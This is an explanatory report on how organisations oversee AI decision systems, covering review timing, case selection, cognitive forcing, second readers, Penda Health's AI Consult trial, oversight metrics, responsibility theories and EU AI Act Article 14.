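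An organisation can gain time for human review by holding a process in a safe state, as Safe Mode Management does in drilling, or by delaying only the step that it cannot undo. For instance, a bank could let its AI system approve payments immediately but wait before releasing large payments to new recipients. If a suspicious payment waits 11 minutes for a reviewer, who then needs 10 minutes to reach the customer, the delay must be at least 21 minutes.

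Delaying payments helps only if someone checks them during the delay, and it inconveniences honest customers. Suppose a bank delays 1,000 payments a day, two of them are frauds of $20,000 each, and the delay lets staff stop one. This saves an average of $20 per delayed payment, so the delay is worthwhile if its average cost to the bank and its customers is less than that.

### Choosing which cases people see

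The strongest evidence for concentrating people's attention on selected cases comes from the MASAI trial, in which AI decided which mammograms needed two readers. The AI selected cases by risk, but an organisation should also consider what a mistake would cost. If an AI decision has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $200, the expected loss is $20. If the chance is 1% but a mistake would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $500. The second decision needs a reviewer more, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

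The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still not refer the case to a person, unless its designers have given it a way to do so. A system can also give a wrong answer with low uncertainty. In the earlier example, 80 errors remained among the 9,000 cases that nobody checked. A random sample of 300 of those cases would contain two or three errors. Correcting them would make little difference, but they could alert the organisation to a fault affecting many other cases.

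Sampling, like any audit done afterwards, may come too late for the people affected. The EDPS recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also recommends samples that cover different groups of people, since a system may work well on average but badly for one group.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting someone's quick judgement to make them think a decision through. Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in the 199-participant experiment mentioned earlier.

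Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the photos. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing procedures, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

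| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Photos that the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but it more than tripled accuracy on the quarter of photos where the AI was wrong. People without AI still did much better on those photos. The averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, though this fall may be due to chance. If the fall is real, forcing would do more harm than good with an AI that is wrong in only 2% of cases, unless following wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting good advice.

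The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the results also don't show that judging first works better than the other two. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from cognitive forcing than others did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

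In the later heart-sound experiment, doctors and students who judged first did no better than the others when the AI failed. The type of error may explain why the two experiments had different results. In the food experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant could see that it had overlooked the rice. The heart-sound participants had nothing so easy to check, so judging first gave them their own answer but no good reason to prefer it to the AI's.

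Recording people's first answers can still help an organisation measure oversight, as it helped the researchers in the heart-sound experiment. The EDPS suggests collecting such answers when there is no urgency, to detect automation bias.

### A second reader

Under the "four-eyes principle", two people examine the same decision. The second person may review the first person's decision, or each may judge the case without knowing the other's opinion, so that the first doesn't influence the second.

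The effect depends on how the organisation settles disagreements. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases and 200 errors, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors and overturned 3% of the correct outputs left 374 errors. Now suppose a second reviewer is equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can overturn an output | 168 | 579 | 611 |
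| Both must agree to overturn it | 72 | 9 | 137 |

Letting either reviewer overturn an output is better only if a missed error is more than about six times as harmful as a wrongful override. That may be true of a missed cancer, but probably not of most refused refunds.

Real reviewers' mistakes overlap, so requiring agreement helps less than in the table. Berger and colleagues found that second judges often repeated the AI's errors even without seeing its answers. Two reviewers may also each leave the checking to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified in a worked example of AI in hiring. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted to discuss their work with other reviewers. Discussion need not make their judgements less independent if they record their own decisions first.

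### When AI checks the clinician

The second reader can also be an AI. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a system that checks these clinicians' decisions.

When a clinician finishes entering symptoms, tests, a diagnosis or medicines, a language model (GPT-4o) reviews the record so far. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell if it has advice that the clinician may choose to read. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

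Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. The company therefore moved the check to when the clinician moves on from a field in the record, and later reduced the average response time to under three seconds.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the system.

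Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

These results come from the seven weeks after an introductory month. During that month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were smaller and may have been due to chance. At the start, clinicians who saw the warnings left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, a similar share to clinicians whose warnings the system recorded but did not show. Penda then coached the clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% for the others. Penda had also made the system faster, so the study cannot separate the effect of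 coaching from that of speed.

The raters judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes instead of better care. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether a visit contained an error. This makes any single rating unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, because the raters didn't know which group each visit came from.

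The benefit to patients is less certain. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

Penda's effort to reduce unresolved warnings could also encourage automation bias. The raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis and 21% of those that ended with a green tick. Since more than half of the diagnoses marked red seemed acceptable to the raters, a clinician who tries to clear every red warning may replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

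### Planted errors and practice

Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon, so their attention can fade. Threat-image projection adds a picture of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted it. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep people engaged when they oversee automated systems, but gives no figures on how much it improves detection.

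A lender could do something similar by planting 100 false recommendations among 10,000 real ones. If the system were wrong in 2% of the real cases, the reviewer would see about one error in every 34 cases instead of one in every 50. If she caught 60 of the planted errors, she would probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind in the long run. She might do worse on the system's own errors if the planted ones were easier to spot.

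The organisation also has to remove every planted error before it can do harm, even if the reviewer approves it. A lender can avoid harm by inventing an applicant, but a false test result in a real patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment. Drillers can practise on a simulated kick without disturbing a live well.

Simulators also let people practise without the automation. The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots lacked adequate training for flying without automation in that situation, and all 228 people on board died. The crash shows that a lack of practice can have fatal consequences, but it does not establish how much practice people need.

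When clinicians practise on real patients without AI, those patients lose the benefit of its help. In trials, endoscopists found adenomas in about eight more patients per 100 when they used AI. If an endoscopist worked without it on 50 of her 1,000 patients a year, she would probably find adenomas in about four fewer patients. This practice is worthwhile if it preserves enough skill to prevent greater harm when the AI fails or is unavailable.

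### How to tell whether oversight works

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean either a good system or inattentive officers, because an override rate combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = hit rate × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

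Each reviewer in this table overrides 200 of 10,000 outputs, an override rate of 2%:

| | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewer | 220 | 180 | 20 | 60 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 170 | 30 | 860 |
| Excellent system, reviewer who overrides it for weak reasons | 20 | 5 | 195 | 210 |

The share of unresolved red warnings at Penda is hard to interpret because, as Korom and colleagues note, clinicians may not have seen a warning, not have read it, or have decided it was wrong.

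To find out how well a reviewer performs, an organisation has to check some of her approvals as well as her overrides. Suppose experts re-examine all 200 of her overrides and find that 120 were right. They also check 500 of her 9,800 approvals and find that five were wrong, which suggests that she missed about 98 errors in total. She therefore caught an estimated 120 of 218 errors, a hit rate of 55%. She also overrode about 0.8% of the AI's correct outputs, which is her estimated false-alarm rate.

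The hit rate depends heavily on those five errors, so with a sample of 500, the true figure could plausibly be from about 35% to 79%. Planting 100 errors would cost less and give a more precise estimate, but only for errors like the planted ones. An organisation that can afford both should compare the results.

Response times need a different test. Practice drills should be timed from the first detectable sign of trouble until the person's action has taken effect. The organisation should report how often people finished within the intervention window, not just their average time. It should also leave some drills unannounced, because people who expect a problem will notice it sooner. Even if a crew succeeds in all 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

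### When nobody can oversee the system

Tests may show that reviewers respond too late or catch too few errors even with enough time and training. Gaube and colleagues think live oversight may not be feasible for systems where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in restrictions before anyone uses them. People can still watch for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain, restrict or withdraw the system.

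Air traffic control shows how to prepare for a loss of normal oversight. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while controllers look for a fault. According to Gaube and colleagues, many organisations therefore keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. When these organisations identify conditions that make oversight infeasible, they can restrict operations, ask developers to redesign the software and inform regulators, who may change the certification requirements.

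Gaube and colleagues leave open what regulators should do when no arrangement makes meaningful oversight possible, but the EDPS says governments should prohibit systems that violate the law or fundamental rights instead of relying on a person to correct them. It also rejects using a reviewer to excuse a system that doesn't work well enough. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

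## Should a human keep the last word when the machine is more accurate?

In the earlier example, an AI system working alone made 200 errors in 10,000 cases. When a reviewer checked every case and could overrule the system, 374 errors remained, so giving her the last word added 174. Some people would accept these extra errors to keep a person answerable for each decision. Others would remove the reviewer, or give people authority over the system as a whole instead of over single cases.

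### Reasons to let a person decide each case

People harmed by a decision can demand an explanation from the doctor or loan officer who made it, and a court or employer can punish that person, whereas neither is possible with software. But a hospital or bank can be held accountable for its system without giving an employee the power to overrule each output, just as a drug company is accountable for pills that nobody inspects one by one. A doctor who signs a refusal after 1.2 seconds is formally accountable but lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for responsibility.

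People also need a way to challenge decisions about them, and a human reviewer can consider facts that never reached the database. The reviewer does not have to check every case. Suppose 100 of the system's 200 errors are wrongly refused loans, and 200 refused applicants complain, 40 of whom were wrongly refused. If a loan officer corrects 60% of those 40 refusals and wrongly reverses 3% of the other 160, she removes 24 errors and adds about five. The total falls to 181, compared with 374 when she reviews everyone. However, the other 60 wrongly refused applicants never complained, perhaps because they did not know they could.

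A system that is more accurate than a human on average may still do worse in situations it has rarely encountered. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have an unusual condition. The program misdiagnoses 50 of them, and a doctor would misdiagnose 20. Among the other 9,900 patients, the program misdiagnoses 2% and the doctor would misdiagnose 5%. If she takes over only the unusual cases, she prevents 30 errors. Each ordinary case she takes over by mistake adds 0.03 errors on average, so 1,000 such mistakes would cancel the benefit.

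The argument for giving a human the last word depends on whether that person can recognise an unusual case. Loan officers added more to profits when they knew something about a borrower that was missing from the records. But most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not report that the AI had become unreliable, even after ten wrong answers in a row.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what control requires when nobody approves each action. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds, roughly, that people control what they do if the process behind their actions responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions, which they apply to machines together with the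 people and organisations around them.

The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. An insulin pump meets it if it keeps a sleeping patient's blood sugar in the range that she and her doctor chose. The algorithm that sold futures in the 2010 flash crash probably did not, because it responded only to trading volume, and the fund presumably cared what price it got. The staff could have switched the algorithm off, so a stop button is not enough to meet the condition.

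The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose a hospital program performs badly on children. Its developers know this but don't know that the hospital uses it on children, while the doctors know only how the hospital uses it. If nobody is in a position to put these facts together, the condition is not met, even if a doctor signs every result.

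The two conditions can conflict. If a program responds to patients' symptoms more reliably than a tired doctor, letting it decide may improve tracking. Somebody must still understand the program well enough to answer for it, but that could be the head of the department instead of the doctor on duty. The theory does not specify how responsive a system must be, or whose reasons should count when an insurer wants to save money and a patient wants another week of care.

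### The harm a reviewer can do

If the 174 extra errors are missed diagnoses, the hospital has harmed patients so that a doctor could have the last word. A hospital would not normally choose a less accurate blood test just because its staff felt more responsible for the result.

One argument for keeping human judgment is that every copy of a program makes the same errors. If 500 hospitals use a program that cannot recognise a certain rare tumour, every patient with that tumour gets the wrong result, and a second hospital using the program will repeat it. If doctors miss the tumour 30% of the time, most of these patients still get the right diagnosis, and a second opinion may help the rest. The program may still make fewer errors in total, so this is a reason to keep some independent human diagnosis, but not necessarily to let a doctor overrule the program in every case.

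A reviewer who changes nothing can also do harm by making a bad system look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required officials to have discretion to overrule the machine, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from research on human-machine decisions that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the official who is supposed to correct mistakes instead of explaining why it should use the algorithm at all.

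Green's first conclusion is too strong for some uses in this field. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians and the AI did better together than either alone. His second conclusion fits Robodebt and Watson for Oncology, where organisations relied on reviewers who could not do the job. But a survey of policies cannot show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they could not have promised human review.

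### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compared this role to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

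Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

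The US National Transportation Safety Board found, however, that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the loss of attention that such a job tends to cause. A criminal case against the driver deals with only the first finding.

The people at the controls do not always take the blame. Regulators fined Knight and Citigroup as firms. After the Macondo blowout, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The US Justice Department also charged the two well site leaders with manslaughter but dropped those charges in 2015. Who is held responsible depends on the law, whom prosecutors choose to pursue, and who was closest to the controls.

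US courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a second scan costs $300 and has a 0.1% chance of preventing a $1 million loss from a tumour that the AI missed. Skipping the scan would be negligent, because the expected loss of $1,000 is more than the scan costs. Htin argues that a doctor's burden approaches infinity when she has to verify a pattern that no human can see. This is too pessimistic, because the doctor may be able to check the AI's conclusion with another test without following its reasoning.

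Htin would place more of the duty on organisations. The organisation using the system would have to design a review that people can carry out, the developer would have to show that the system is robust, and both would have to monitor it and report failures. This could help social workers who use predictive programs. Htin writes that people now blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the program and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they accept a discriminatory result.

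EU law is moving partly in this direction. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the revised Product Liability Directive lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive can help a patient injured by faulty software, but it does not cover the purely financial loss of someone wrongly refused a loan. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

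### Giving institutions the authority

Green proposes that governments rely on institutional oversight instead of individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

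An institution can find patterns of error that no single reviewer sees. It can then limit the system's use or withdraw it, which prevents more errors than correcting them one by one. Private firms have no obvious equivalent of Green's public vote, so a regulator or an independent committee would have to take its place.

But institutions can be slow, and they may not want to know the answer. The Post Office kept prosecuting people despite evidence against its accounting system, and Cigna set up its own batch refusals. An annual audit is also too late for a patient whose treatment ends on Thursday, so someone with authority over her case has to be available before then.

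Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that good oversight depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. A confident AI answer may discourage a doctor from asking a colleague for advice, so she loses a chance to learn and hear criticism. Banks does not test this theory, but it suggests that a hospital should protect time for discussing cases as well as reviewing them.

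The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a person to be involved without deciding what that person is for. They distinguish nine roles the person can serve, and the table applies six of them to the settings discussed here.

| Role | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | A doctor overrules a wrong diagnosis | Better judgement than the system in the cases she changes |
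| Providing resilience | A driller closes the well when the software fails | The skill and time to stop or run the process |
| Justifying decisions | A loan officer explains a refusal | Knowledge of the real reasons |
| Protecting dignity | A clinician listens to a patient before her care ends | Time to listen and a willingness to reconsider |
| Taking responsibility | A manager answers for a trading system | Enough power and knowledge to make blame fair |
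| Adding friction | A bank employee confirms a large payment | A pause long enough to notice a problem |

The other three roles are to stand in for human values or show that somebody has done something, to preserve jobs, and to help people use the system. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine may be a poor choice for correcting errors but still the right person to explain a refusal. That person may not need the power to change every output, but an explanation will mean little to applicants if nobody can act on their replies.

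### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives people power over individual outputs and places duties on organisations. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of trouble
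- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. It also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

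Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment followed some of the AI's wrong advice despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that providers must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and incentives affect how people use the system. They suggest the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

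The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the Annex III rules unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that starts using a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years.

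Adding a human reviewer does not take an AI system out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's purpose. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor, such as preparing a file or improving work that a person has already finished. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reads the draft as saying explicitly that a reviewer who cannot in practice overturn the output does not change the classification. The Commission's general rule is broader and applies even to a reviewer who has that power. If the system is high-risk, a reviewer who cannot overturn its output also falls short of what Article 14 requires.

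The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

### Which systems Article 14 covers

| System | Does Article 14 apply? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring individual borrowers | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
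| Scoring companies only | No | None |
| Trading or choosing investments | No | None |
| Setting individual life or health insurance prices | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Reading scans or controlling insulin doses | Yes, if the device needs an outside safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Steering a well or ranking prospects | Generally no | None |
| Detecting gas and shutting down equipment on land | Possibly | 2 August 2028 |

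In finance, the Act protects individual borrowers more than markets. Annex III's exhaustive list of uses does not include trading. The rules for regulated products do not cover it either, because the European Commission does not count purely financial loss as a danger to health, safety or property. An algorithm like Knight's would therefore fall outside Article 14, though the EU's separate trading standard would require a kill function. The draft also excludes systems that assess companies for loans, even when the owner's own creditworthiness backs the loan.

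A general-purpose language model can fall under the Act if a bank uses it to score individuals. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed AI systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded those purposes in all its documents. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes it.

Much diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and adding a clinician's review would not change that. For insurance, the high-risk list covers only assessing risk and setting prices, so a private insurer's program for refusing claims, like PxDx, would probably fall outside it. The list does include programs that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, even when a private company runs them for a public authority.

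Drilling is mostly outside Article 14. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of gas, but only when the organisation using them is officially a "critical entity", and drilling a well is not supply in the ordinary sense. Product safety law could also bring some drilling AI under the article. The draft's example is AI that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown in an explosive atmosphere, and such a system on a land rig could be covered. But the EU's law on pressure equipment excludes blowout preventers and other well-control equipment. That law and the one on explosive atmospheres also exclude mobile offshore units, such as the Deepwater Horizon, and the equipment on board. Offshore drillers therefore depend on offshore safety rules and regulators such as Havtil for the power to intervene.

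### Disagreements about facts and about values

People who want a doctor to have the last word because she catches rare mistakes should change their minds if a long trial shows that the AI system makes fewer errors alone than with a doctor who can overrule it, for every group of patients and in unusual cases too. But someone who thinks patients are entitled to another person's judgement could accept all the trial's results and still want the doctor to decide.

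Several other disputes are factual. Researchers could measure whether agencies are more willing to buy faulty systems when they are promised a human reviewer, whether people can tell when a case is unlike those a program was trained on, and how often institutions withdraw a system after a bad audit. These results would not determine how many extra errors are worth accepting to let a person decide, or whether an injury caused by a careless doctor is worse than the same injury caused by a program that nobody could have corrected.

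Whether a human should keep the last word depends less on values in drilling and trading than in lending and medicine. Drilling crews and investors mainly want the arrangement that prevents the most deaths and losses, and a firm on the other side of a trade rarely cares whether a person approved it, so evidence could settle most of the argument. A borrower or patient may also want someone to listen to her and explain the decision, even if that person is less accurate than the machine.
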